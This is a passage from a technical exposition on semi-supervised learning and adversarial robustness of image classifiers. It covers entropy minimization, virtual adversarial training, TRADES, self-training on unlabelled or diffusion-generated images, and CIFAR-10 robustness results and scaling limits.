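−Σ log f_y(x) over labelled examples (x, y) + λ Σ H(f(x)) over unlabelled inputs x

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With two classes, an input on the decision boundary gets the prediction (0.5, 0.5). The penalty is therefore large when the boundary runs through many unlabelled points, and training can reduce it by moving the boundary somewhere emptier.

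The line from the first section has A at 0, B at 4 and six unlabelled points from 0.5 to 3. Suppose the probability of B at x is 1/(1 + e^(−4(x − b))), which puts the boundary at b. The six entropies add up to 1.62 with b = 2 and 0.48 with b = 3.5. The label loss is nearly zero with b = 2 but 0.13 with b = 3.5, because 3.5 is close to the labelled point at 4. At λ = 1 the totals are 1.62 and 0.60, so the boundary in the gap, at 3.5, has the lower total. If λ is below about 0.11, the boundary at 2 has the lower total.

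### The penalty as a prior

Grandvalet and Bengio derived this loss from maximum a posteriori estimation, which picks the parameters θ that are most probable given the data. By Bayes' rule, these parameters maximize the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior. If labels are missing at random, unlabelled inputs don't affect the likelihood, so they can affect the estimate only through the prior.

The belief to encode is that the classes overlap little, or more exactly that the entropy of the label given the input has some small expected value c. Many priors satisfy this. Grandvalet and Bengio take the one that assumes least beyond it, which the maximum entropy principle gives as

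P(θ) ∝ exp(−λH(θ))

where c determines λ. Taking the logarithm and adding the log-likelihood gives the loss above with its sign reversed. The true H(θ) averages over all possible inputs, whose distribution the learner doesn't know, so the method uses the unlabelled sample instead. On the line with λ = 1, this prior makes the boundary at 3.5 about 3.1 times as probable as the one at 2, and the two labels reduce the ratio to about 2.8.

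The form of this prior is fixed before training, but the regions where it discourages a decision boundary depend on the unlabelled inputs. Anyone who can add unlabelled inputs can therefore change those regions.

Grandvalet and Bengio also tested what happens when the assumption is false. They drew data from two clusters in 50 dimensions but labelled them so that the true boundary cut both clusters in half. They chose λ by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-out labelled examples. The chosen values were near zero, and the error was almost the same as without unlabelled data. A mixture model, which fits one bell-shaped cluster to each class, got steadily worse as unlabelled data were added. Cross-validation needs enough labelled data to choose λ well, so it isn't a reliable safeguard when there are only a handful of labels.

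### Why confidence needs smoothness

A flexible network can have a low entropy penalty even if its predictions don't follow the clusters. Suppose it assigns the six unlabelled points on the line alternately to A and B, each with probability 0.99. The entropies add up to 0.34, which is less than with the boundary at 3.5, even though the predicted class changes five times within one cluster. The penalty is computed only at the points themselves, so a sharp jump between two of them doesn't increase it.

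Grandvalet and Bengio noticed that their sample average is a poor estimate of the true entropy for functions that change abruptly between data points, so they added a smoothness penalty. Wang (2018), in *Adversarial confidence and smoothness regularizations for scalable unsupervised discriminative learning*, calls a model with such abrupt changes "confident yet jittery". Wang argues that a classifier should learn a function that is nearly constant within each class and changes only between classes, which requires both confidence and smoothness.

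### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training encourages smoothness by finding the small change to each input that moves the model's prediction furthest from its current value, then penalizing that movement. It needs no label, unlike ordinary adversarial training, which looks for the change that most increases the error on the true label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), and a longer paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), combined it with entropy minimization.

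The distance between two predictions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p, q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

which is zero when they are equal. If the prediction moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.23. The method seeks the perturbation r of Euclidean length at most ε that makes D(p(x), p(x + r)) largest.

An attack can't start by following the gradient, as it normally would, because the divergence is at its minimum at r = 0 and the gradient there is zero. Near that point, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is now the matrix of second derivatives. The worst direction is the leading eigenvector of H, along which the divergence curves most. Power iteration, which the GloRo certifier applies to its weight matrices, finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H.

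The program never has to write H down, which would take millions of entries even for a small picture. One update works as follows:

1. Compute the current prediction p(x) and hold it fixed.
2. Pick a random direction d of length 1, move the input by a tiny amount ξd (Miyato and colleagues use ξ = 10⁻⁶), and compute the gradient of the divergence there. Divided by ξ, this gradient is approximately Hd.
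3. Rescale the gradient to length ε. This is the perturbation r.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the divergence between p(x) and the prediction at x + r, together with the loss on the labelled examples.

Miyato and colleagues found that one multiplication was enough in practice. This may be because, as Wang's paper shows, the rank of H is at most the number of classes. With ten classes and 3,072 pixel values, at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions have any curvature, and the first multiplication removes the random vector's components in the rest.

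Applying this local rule to every unlabelled point also spreads labels within each cluster. In a two-dimensional test with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, the network at first assigned parts of the same cluster to different classes. The penalty was highest for points near the boundary, so gradient descent reduced it by moving the boundary out of the clusters until each had one label. Labels thus spread along the chain of close neighbours described in the first section.

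On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and no data augmentation, smoothing in random directions gave a test error of 18.56 per cent, and virtual adversarial training reduced it to 14.87 per cent. With a larger network, virtual adversarial training gave 14.18 per cent, and adding entropy minimization reduced this to 13.15 per cent. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adding entropy minimization reduced the error from 5.77 to 4.28 per cent with 1,000 labels. All these errors were measured on ordinary test images.

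### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used the same kind of penalty as a defence. They split the robust error, which is 100 per cent minus the robust accuracy, into two parts. The natural error counts inputs that are already misclassified, and the boundary error counts correctly classified inputs within ε of the decision boundary. When the cluster assumption holds on the line and the boundary is at 3.5, the robust error at radius 0.6 is 25 per cent, all of it boundary error.

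Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

loss(f(x), y) + β · [ the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Adversarial training compares the prediction at x + δ with the label, while the TRADES penalty compares it with the prediction at x. The search for δ starts from a slightly noisy copy of x because the penalty's gradient at x is again zero. On CIFAR-10, the search then takes ten gradient steps, keeping each pixel value within 0.031 of its original.

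The weight β controls the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. On a mid-sized network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5 to 50.6 per cent and reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.3 to 81.7 per cent. On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES kept 56.6 per cent accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack, compared with 47.0 per cent for the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. Using 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES figure only to 56.4 per cent, so further steps would probably make little difference, though a different kind of attack could still lower it more. An earlier penalty that compared each picture with a randomly noised copy left 0.15 per cent accuracy under attack, so searching for the worst direction matters a great deal.

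The penalty can also favor the wrong classifier. Zhang and colleagues describe a line on which the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. An attacker can defeat a classifier with zero natural error at every point on this line. A constant classifier is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its output, and the classifier trained with TRADES approaches it as β grows.

The penalty doesn't use y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines the penalty with pseudo-labels in robust self-training, which the next section covers.

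### Spreading labels over a graph

An older approach connects the data points directly. Manifold regularization, which Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani set out in 2006, builds a graph in which each pair of points has a weight w_ij that is larger the closer they are. To the label loss and an ordinary smoothness penalty it adds

γ Σ w_ij (f(x_i) − f(x_j))²

where γ sets the strength. A difference in score between close neighbours is expensive, so the score changes mainly across weak links.

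On the line, the labelled A has a fixed score of 0, the labelled B has a fixed score of 1, and a link joins each point to the next. The six links of length 0.5 have a weight of 1, and the link across the gap has a weight of 0.1. The penalty is smallest when the change across each link is inversely proportional to its weight, so 10/16 of the total change occurs across the gap. The score at 3 is then 6/16, or 0.375, and all six unlabelled points are assigned to A. If the gap also had a weight of 1, the score at 3 would be 0.86 and that point would be assigned to B. So the result depends heavily on how the weights fall with distance.

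Grandvalet and Bengio compared entropy minimization with a related graph method from *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (2004). On their 50-dimensional clusters, the graph method had an error of 21 to 30 per cent, compared with 8 to 11 per cent for entropy minimization. They acknowledge that the test was unfair to the graph method, because the data did not lie near a low-dimensional surface and local methods need far more points in so many dimensions.

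Their second test was to recognize seven expressions in photographs of faces. The graph method had an error rate of 63.8 per cent, against 52.0 for entropy minimization. The collection contained several pictures of each person, so a picture's nearest neighbours were likely to show the same person with a different expression. The pictures therefore clustered by person rather than by expression.

### Self-training and consistency regularization

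In self-training, a model trained on the labelled examples assigns pseudo-labels to unlabelled inputs, usually only where it is confident, and then trains on them as if they were correct, sometimes repeating the cycle. Grandvalet and Bengio show that a standard version of this is equivalent to minimising their loss with λ = 1. Self-training therefore relies implicitly on the cluster assumption, and a smaller λ would give the unlabelled data less weight.

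Consistency regularization trains a model to make the same prediction for different versions of an input. Virtual adversarial training, for example, alters the input with the small perturbation that changes the model's prediction most. Other methods use changes that a person expects not to affect the label, such as shifting or mirroring a picture.

FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines the two ideas. The model first classifies a weakly altered copy of an unlabelled picture, made with a small shift and perhaps a flip. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. FixMatch then distorts the picture strongly, for example in colour and shape, and trains the model to give the distorted copy the same label. Suppose the model predicts (0.97, 0.03) for the weak copy, so the first class becomes the pseudo-label. If it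 predicts (0.6, 0.4) for the strong copy, the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. If it had predicted (0.9, 0.1) for the weak copy, the picture would add nothing to the loss, because 0.9 is below the threshold. The threshold serves the same purpose as the entropy penalty, and the distortions replace the ball of radius ε with a much larger and more selective neighbourhood. FixMatch does not search for the worst change, so its accuracy is not evidence of robustness to attacks.

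### When unlabelled data help

If the clusters were known and each had one correct label, a single labelled example per cluster would be enough. If the labels are noisy, the learner can take a majority vote within each cluster. When 80 per cent of a cluster belongs to class A, the vote is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time with 5 labelled members, 0.4 per cent with 15, and about 0.04 per cent with 25. Rigollet (2007) proved in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption* that, given enough unlabelled data to find the clusters, the avoidable error falls exponentially with the number of labels.

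Finding the clusters is the harder part. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled Data: Now It Helps, Now It Doesn't*, showed that unlabelled data help when the gap between clusters is wide enough for the unlabelled sample to reveal but too narrow for the labelled sample to reveal alone. On the line, if the only unlabelled points kept are those at 1, 2 and 3, every point is exactly 1 from the next, and the gap between 3 and 4 no longer stands out.

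Both results assume that labels follow the clusters. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) dropped that assumption in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*. They proved that for simple classifiers on a line and smooth input distributions, even knowing the full distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, and they conjectured that this holds much more widely. They also showed that following the clusters can mislead a learner even if each class forms a single hump.

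In experiments consistent with this, Grandvalet and Bengio varied the overlap between two classes and found that unlabelled data helped mostly when the overlap was small. However, these theorems bound only ordinary error and don't consider an attacker. A classifier can have very low ordinary error even when every input is close to a decision boundary.

### Two defences that shape the clusters

A network's inner layers turn each picture into a list of numbers called features. Training can arrange these features into tighter and more widely separated clusters than the pixels form.

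Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, added several terms to the adversarial training loss. Local compactness penalizes the distance between the features of a picture and those of its adversarial version. Global compactness pulls the features of pictures in the same class together (weight 1) and pushes those of different classes apart (weight 0.01). An entropy penalty and a smoothness penalty like that of virtual adversarial training keep the decision boundary out of the clusters.

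On MNIST, adversarial training alone kept 88.1 per cent accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.325. Local compactness raised this to 91.4 per cent, global compactness to 94.5 and the cluster terms to 95.0. The cluster assumption therefore added only about half a point. Even that gain may come from smoothness alone, since the paper's listed settings give the entropy penalty a weight of zero on MNIST.

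The gains on CIFAR-10 depend on the network. For a small convolutional network, the full method raised accuracy under attack from 33.1 to 37.7 per cent. A stronger attack, which tried every wrong class, reduced these figures to 18.7 and 22.6 per cent, so the simpler attack had missed many of the network's failures. For a residual network, accuracy under the stronger attack was 41.2 per cent without the method's extra terms and 41.4 per cent with them. Bui and colleagues tested with three attacks that all follow gradients in much the same way, so the figures are loose upper bounds on the networks' true robustness.

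ClusTR, which Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, proposed, makes the clusters the classifier. It assigns an input to the class with the nearest cluster centre in feature space. If μ₁ is the nearest centre, μ₂ is the nearest one of another class, and the feature map f has Lipschitz constant L, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

(‖f(x) − μ₂‖² − ‖f(x) − μ₁‖²) / (2L‖μ₂ − μ₁‖)

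If the centres are at 0 and 4 on a line and f(x) = 1, this is (9 − 1)/(8L) = 1/L, which is the distance from f(x) to the midpoint between the centres, divided by L.

Training takes an ordinary classifier without its last layer and fine-tunes it with a loss that pulls features towards their own class's centres and pushes them away from other classes' centres. This increases the numerator but doesn't control L, so the network could separate its clusters by magnifying small differences between inputs. Alfarra and colleagues calculated certified radii for small networks on synthetic data, where they could estimate L closely. For images, they tested robustness with attacks. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent for a 100-step gradient attack that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. "Quick TRADES" is a version of TRADES that takes one gradient step to find each perturbation.

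| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.4 |
| Quick TRADES | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| ClusTR | 87.3 | 47.8 |
| ClusTR with quick TRADES | 91.0 | 74.0 |

ClusTR alone does worse than full TRADES under attack, though it never trains on adversarial examples. The combined method does far better than either of its parts, and such a large gain is a reason for caution. Its class probabilities depend on exponentials of squared distances, which can become almost flat away from the boundary and leave a standard attack with little gradient to follow. When Alfarra and colleagues attacked the clustering loss instead of the usual one, accuracy fell from 74.0 to 66.5 per cent. Only the attack's objective had changed, so the original figure was at least 7.5 points too high, and a more thorough attack might lower it further. Alfarra and colleagues consider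 the drop marginal, and they claim robustness only against this family of gradient attacks.

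## Does unlabelled or generated data make a model robust to adversarial perturbations?

A network can be much less robust on new pictures than on its training pictures. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the resulting network classified nearly all the training pictures correctly, but only 47 per cent of the test pictures. Its accuracy on unaltered test pictures was about 87 per cent. They suspected that robustness needs more examples than ordinary accuracy does, and proved it for a simple model of the data.

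### Two noisy clouds

The model has two classes, and the inputs of each class form a round cloud. A fair coin picks the label y, which is 1 or −1, and the input is

x = yμ + noise

Here μ is a fixed vector with d entries and length √d, and the noise in each entry is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The entries of μ are typically about 1 in size, so for simplicity let each be exactly 1 or −1. The learner doesn't know μ, so it estimates it with w, the average of y·x over its training examples. It labels a new input x as 1 if the score w·x is positive, and −1 otherwise.

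Let d be 100 million, about the number of values in a 33-megapixel colour photograph, and let σ be 100. The noise in any single entry is much larger than the signal, but the score adds up 100 million entries, so most of the noise cancels. A classifier trained on one example is right 84 per cent of the time, and one trained on 100 examples is practically always right.

If an attacker can change every entry of the input by up to ε = 0.25, the best attack moves each entry against the sign of the matching entry of w. This lowers the correct class's score by ε|wᵢ| per entry, while the signal raises it by 1 per entry on average. After 100 examples, each entry of w is 1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, so its average size is about 8. The attack therefore removes about 2 per entry, twice the signal, and robust accuracy is practically zero. An attacker who knows w can make its errors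 add up, instead of cancelling as they do for a random input.

More examples make w less noisy. In this case, robust accuracy reaches 50 per cent at about 410 examples and 97 per cent at 500. A robust classifier exists however many examples there are, because the attacker removes only a quarter of the signal when w = μ.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1 per cent if σ is below a constant times d^(1/4). The number n of examples needed for robust accuracy satisfies

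c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′

for some constants c and c′, as long as ε is not too small and at most 1/4. The upper limit is for the averaging method. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm when μ is random, so a cleverer method cannot get around it. With fewer examples, the expected robust accuracy is barely above 50 per cent, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves.

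*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives explicit constants for the limits. In the example, where ε²√d is 625, no algorithm beats chance with 625/(8 log d) examples, which is about 4. Averaging has a robust error of at most 0.1 per cent with 4 × 625 = 2,500 examples, although a direct calculation shows that about 560 are enough. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which consists of 3,072 numbers, the lower limit is about 0.05 examples, so it rules nothing out. The model shows how a gap can arise, but it doesn't predict its size for small photographs.

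How many more examples a model needs for robustness than for ordinary accuracy also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every entry of the input is exactly 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each entry to 1 or −1 needs no more than it does for ordinary accuracy, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network substantially reduced the number of examples it needed to be robust. Correct prior knowledge about the inputs can therefore replace extra data.

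### One label and many unlabelled inputs

Carmon and colleagues show that most of the extra examples in the two-cloud model don't need labels. They use self-training, with the averaging method for both the first classifier and the final one. The final estimate, taken over the pseudo-labelled inputs, is

w = aμ + the average of (pseudo-label × noise)

where a is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. In the example, one labelled input gives pseudo-labels that are 84 per cent correct, so a is 0.68. Wrong pseudo-labels weaken the signal by about a third, but the second term shrinks as the number of inputs grows. About 1,100 unlabelled inputs are enough for 97 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 500 labelled ones. The theorem asks for far more, 288ε²√d or 180,000, but this number grows with d at the same rate as the upper limit for labelled examples.

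The proof requires a to be at least 1/6, which means that at least 58 per cent of the pseudo-labels are correct. It relies on the line between the centres of the two clouds also being the direction that separates the labels. This lets a classifier only slightly better than chance use the unlabelled inputs to find that direction more precisely. If the first classifier were wrong more often than right, a would be negative. More unlabelled inputs would then make w point more precisely in the wrong direction, and the final classifier would be stable but almost always wrong.

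Unlabelled inputs that belong to neither cloud also hurt the method. Carmon and colleagues show that if only half the unlabelled inputs are relevant, the method needs twice as many relevant inputs, so four times as many in total.

### Half a million tiny images

For real pictures, Carmon and colleagues used robust self-training. They trained a first network in the ordinary way, because it was only needed to supply good pseudo-labels, then trained a second on the labelled and pseudo-labelled pictures together with the TRADES loss. They took the unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. To choose among them, they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of the ten" and kept the 50,000 best candidates for each CIFAR-10 class.

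With these 500,000 extra pictures, accuracy under the strongest attack tested was 62.5 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent for TRADES without them. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 84.9 to 89.7 per cent. A network trained on the same extra pictures and pseudo-labels with an ordinary loss reached 96.4 per cent ordinary accuracy but 0 per cent under attack. The extra pictures therefore improved robustness only when the loss also required the network's prediction to be stable around each one.

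Adding images mattered much more than having their true labels. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised accuracy under attack from 75.3 to 86.0 per cent, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Using the true labels instead gave 86.4 per cent.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* They used 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and treated another 32,000 as unlabelled. Accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack was 54.1 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best method that used only the 4,000 labelled pictures and 55.5 per cent with all the labels. In another test, the pseudo-labels came from a classifier that was wrong 48 per cent of the time, and the result was still 6.3 points better than training without the unlabelled pictures. Their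 explanation is that an adversarially trained network makes most of its errors under attack because small changes to a picture change its answer, not because it misclassifies the original, and training can penalise this instability without labels.

Adding pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images to the full CIFAR-10 training set produced less clear gains. Under a stronger attack, 200,000 extra pictures raised accuracy from 52.6 to 53.4 per cent in a network with the same design as TRADES, but 500,000 lowered it to 49.0 per cent. A much deeper network trained with 200,000 extra pictures reached 56.3 per cent, but the paper reports no equally deep network trained without the extra pictures, so depth may account for much of that gain.

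Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop at 500,000 pictures to those that don't belong to any of the ten classes. They had ranked candidates by the confidence of a classifier trained only on those classes. Carmon and colleagues used an eleventh class, which may explain why the same number of pictures helped in their study, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

### Pictures from a generator

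Since then, researchers have mostly replaced web pictures with generated ones. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) shows that robustness on generated pictures carries over to real ones if the two distributions are close within each class. The paper measures closeness by the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the generated pictures to make their distribution match the real one. Diffusion models improved robustness more than the other generators in its experiments.

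To remove noise well, a diffusion model has to encode where the data are dense. Suppose 90 per cent of clean inputs are 0 and 10 per cent are 4, and a noisy input has the value 2. It is equally far from both, so the best guess, measured by squared error, is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. More generally, for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

best guess = x + σ² ∇ log p(x)

where p is the density of the noisy inputs and ∇ gives the direction in which its logarithm rises fastest. Each denoising step therefore moves the input towards a denser region. Generation starts from pure noise and repeats such steps until it arrives at something like a picture. The trained model is thus an implicit map of the dense regions, which is the information that the cluster assumption needs.

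*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) introduced the recipe of combining TRADES with millions of diffusion-generated images, which later work builds on. Its generators were trained only on the training images of the dataset in question. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares results for different amounts of generated data. The last row of the table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

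| Generated pictures | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34-layer residual | 84.6 | 55.3 |
| 1 million | 28-layer residual | 91.4 | 64.0 |
| 20 million | 28-layer residual | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| 50 million | 70-layer residual | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| 50 million, plus diffusion features | Transformer | 95.1 | 72.0 |
| 300 million | 94-layer residual | 93.7 | 73.7 |

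The networks and the length of training also vary across the rows, so the amount of data does not explain all of the improvement. The second and third rows use the same network, and the combination of twenty times as many pictures and three times as much training added 3.3 points.

The row with diffusion features shows the method of Huang and colleagues, who train the classifier so that its features for an attacked picture resemble those that a diffusion model computes for a lightly noised copy of the original. This added 0.7 points to the same transformer's accuracy. In a check on a smaller setup, they replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy pictures. Accuracy fell from 64.1 to 62.6 per cent, below the 63.4 per cent reached without any such guidance. Exposure to noise evidently isn't enough to produce the gain, which seems to come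 at least partly from learning to reconstruct pictures.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, their best network kept 56.4 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. It started from a large pretrained model and used 4 million generated images. Generated images also help certified training, and Hu and colleagues used them for LipNeXt's best CIFAR-10 results.

### Scaling laws and a plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach can go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. To these runs they fitted a formula for the loss, which combines errors on ordinary and attacked test pictures:

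L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and the other symbols are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains even if both are infinite. Lower-quality pictures increase both B and E, so an imperfect generator limits the result no matter how many pictures it produces.

According to the formula, the previous best network was too large for its amount of data. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more pictures with the same total compute, reached 71.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7 for the earlier network. The largest run reached the 73.7 per cent shown in the table and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues still give 74 per cent as the best empirical result on CIFAR-10 at this perturbation limit.

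With unlimited pictures of perfect quality, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90 per cent. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This estimate extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the computation would be impractical even if the estimate were a thousand times too high. The estimate also assumes current methods, and a better training algorithm could change the curve.

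Some of the remaining error may come from the test images themselves. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong, and GPT-4 classified them as well. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, and some of these clearly showed another one. If people got all the other attacked pictures right, their average accuracy would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted plateau. Without the 727 pictures, the network's score rises from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. There were only three raters, and they had a stake in the result, but the finding suggests that a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what a small picture shows. In those cases the smoothness assumption is false, and more data cannot help.

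### When examples run out

In the two-cloud model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, but for other data it can grow much faster. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1 except the last, which is tiny. The label is an arbitrary function of the large entries, but the sign of the last entry also determines it. An ordinary learner can therefore classify every input correctly using only the last entry. An attacker can erase that entry with a tiny perturbation, so a robust learner has to learn how the label depends on the large entries.

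With 22 large entries, there are about 4.2 million combinations. Each is in effect its own cluster, with a label unrelated to the others. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2 per cent of the combinations, and the learner has to guess the rest. Its robust accuracy therefore averages at most 50.6 per cent, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Smoothness alone can solve such problems if there are enough data. Prach and Lampert prove that if some classifier is perfectly robust to changes of up to δ in each entry of the input, a nearest-neighbour classifier can reach 99 per cent robust accuracy for changes of up to δ/2. For inputs with d entries between 0 and 1, their guarantee requires 37 × (1/δ)^d examples, with 1/δ rounded up. For δ = 0.1 and only ten entries, that is 370 billion examples.

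Real pictures have far more structure than this. Prach and Lampert also trained Lipschitz networks on datasets of different sizes and found that more data reliably increased certified accuracy. According to Brau and colleagues, accuracy grows logarithmically with dataset size, by about 5 percentage points per doubling. Generated pictures seem to help less, since going from 1 million to 20 million in the table added under 1 point per doubling. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first measures certified accuracy for Euclidean perturbations and the second starts from a much larger dataset.

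### What generated pictures add

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7 per cent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a classifier trained only on generated pictures. The generator was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, so it could not supply new facts about the world. The improvement over training on the original pictures must therefore come from the generator's assumptions about the space between them. The classifier learns these assumptions from the generated pictures, which therefore serve as both a prior and data. The robust loss then imposes smoothness around many more points in the dense regions.

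Filtering the pictures can make the data fit the cluster assumption even more closely. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that the earlier recipe kept the 1 million pictures, out of 5 million, that a classifier labelled most confidently. Such a filter tends to remove pictures near the boundary between classes, which makes the gaps between clusters look emptier than they are. The newer work drew its pictures at random to avoid this bias.

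Researchers disagree about how much the quality of generated images matters. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality isn't the main reason these images help. They point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and find that networks trained with them need slightly fewer dimensions to separate the classes. Cleaner clusters could explain both. Bartoldson and colleagues varied image quality deliberately and found that the loss fell as quality improved, which is more direct evidence that quality matters. The two explanations are compatible, since an image can be both realistic and an unusually clear example of its class.

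If much of the benefit comes from clear examples, the method should help least with unusual ones. A generator trained on few 7s with a crossbar will produce few of them, so training on a hundred million more of its digits will mostly enforce smoothness around plain digits.

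## If the classes are well separated, why are trained networks still fragile?

The best network in the last section was trained on 300 million generated pictures and still misclassified about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test pictures under attack. Either no classifier is both accurate and smooth on such pictures, or one exists and training fails to find it. For the standard image collections, most of the evidence suggests that such a classifier exists and training fails to find it, though the proof that it exists has gaps.

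### A classifier made of distances

A simple recipe for a robust classifier comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, the recipe computes the score

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and answers with the class whose score is lowest. Moving an input changes its distance to a class by at most the length of the move, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An input from class A scores 0 for A and at least 2 for every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, the score for A stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the answer is still A. This classifier makes no mistakes, with or without an attack of that size.

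If the cluster assumption holds on the line from the first section, the nearest members of A and B are at 3 and 4, so r = 0.5. An input at 3.4 scores 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. The scores are equal at 3.5, which is also the boundary under the cluster assumption.

Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in four collections of real pictures. For each picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label, using the largest difference in any pixel value as the distance. One of the collections, Restricted ImageNet, contains photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

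| Collection | Smallest distance between training pictures | Smallest distance from a test to a training picture | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The recipe needs a distance between classes of at least twice the attack limit. Relative to that limit, the distance is smallest in SVHN, at about three times, and largest in Restricted ImageNet, at 36 times. Yang and colleagues calculated these figures after removing a handful of training pictures, such as an SVHN picture that appears twice with different labels.

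These measurements don't quite prove that a robust classifier exists for house numbers or animals in general. The recipe uses the distance to every possible member of a class, while the table covers only the collected pictures, and a larger collection could contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

The table also doesn't show that the recipe is practical. If distances can be measured only from the training pictures, the recipe becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. A test picture can be 0.22 from the nearest training picture of another class and further than that from every training picture of its own class, in which case the classifier mislabels it. As Prach and Lampert's constructed example showed, a perfectly robust classifier can exist even when no learner could find it from the available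 data.

### Spheres and cubes

Other researchers have argued that adversarial examples follow from high-dimensional geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem with an obvious solution. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. A rule that checks whether an input is more than 1.15 from the centre is always right and tolerates any perturbation shorter than 0.15.

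A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. Yet an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere, where every point belongs to the same class, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with even a small error rate on the sphere has errors close to most points. The errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a cap around one pole. But in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so nearly all points lie near the equator and the cap must reach almost that far. If the cap contains a share μ of the sphere, the average distance to it is roughly

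Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

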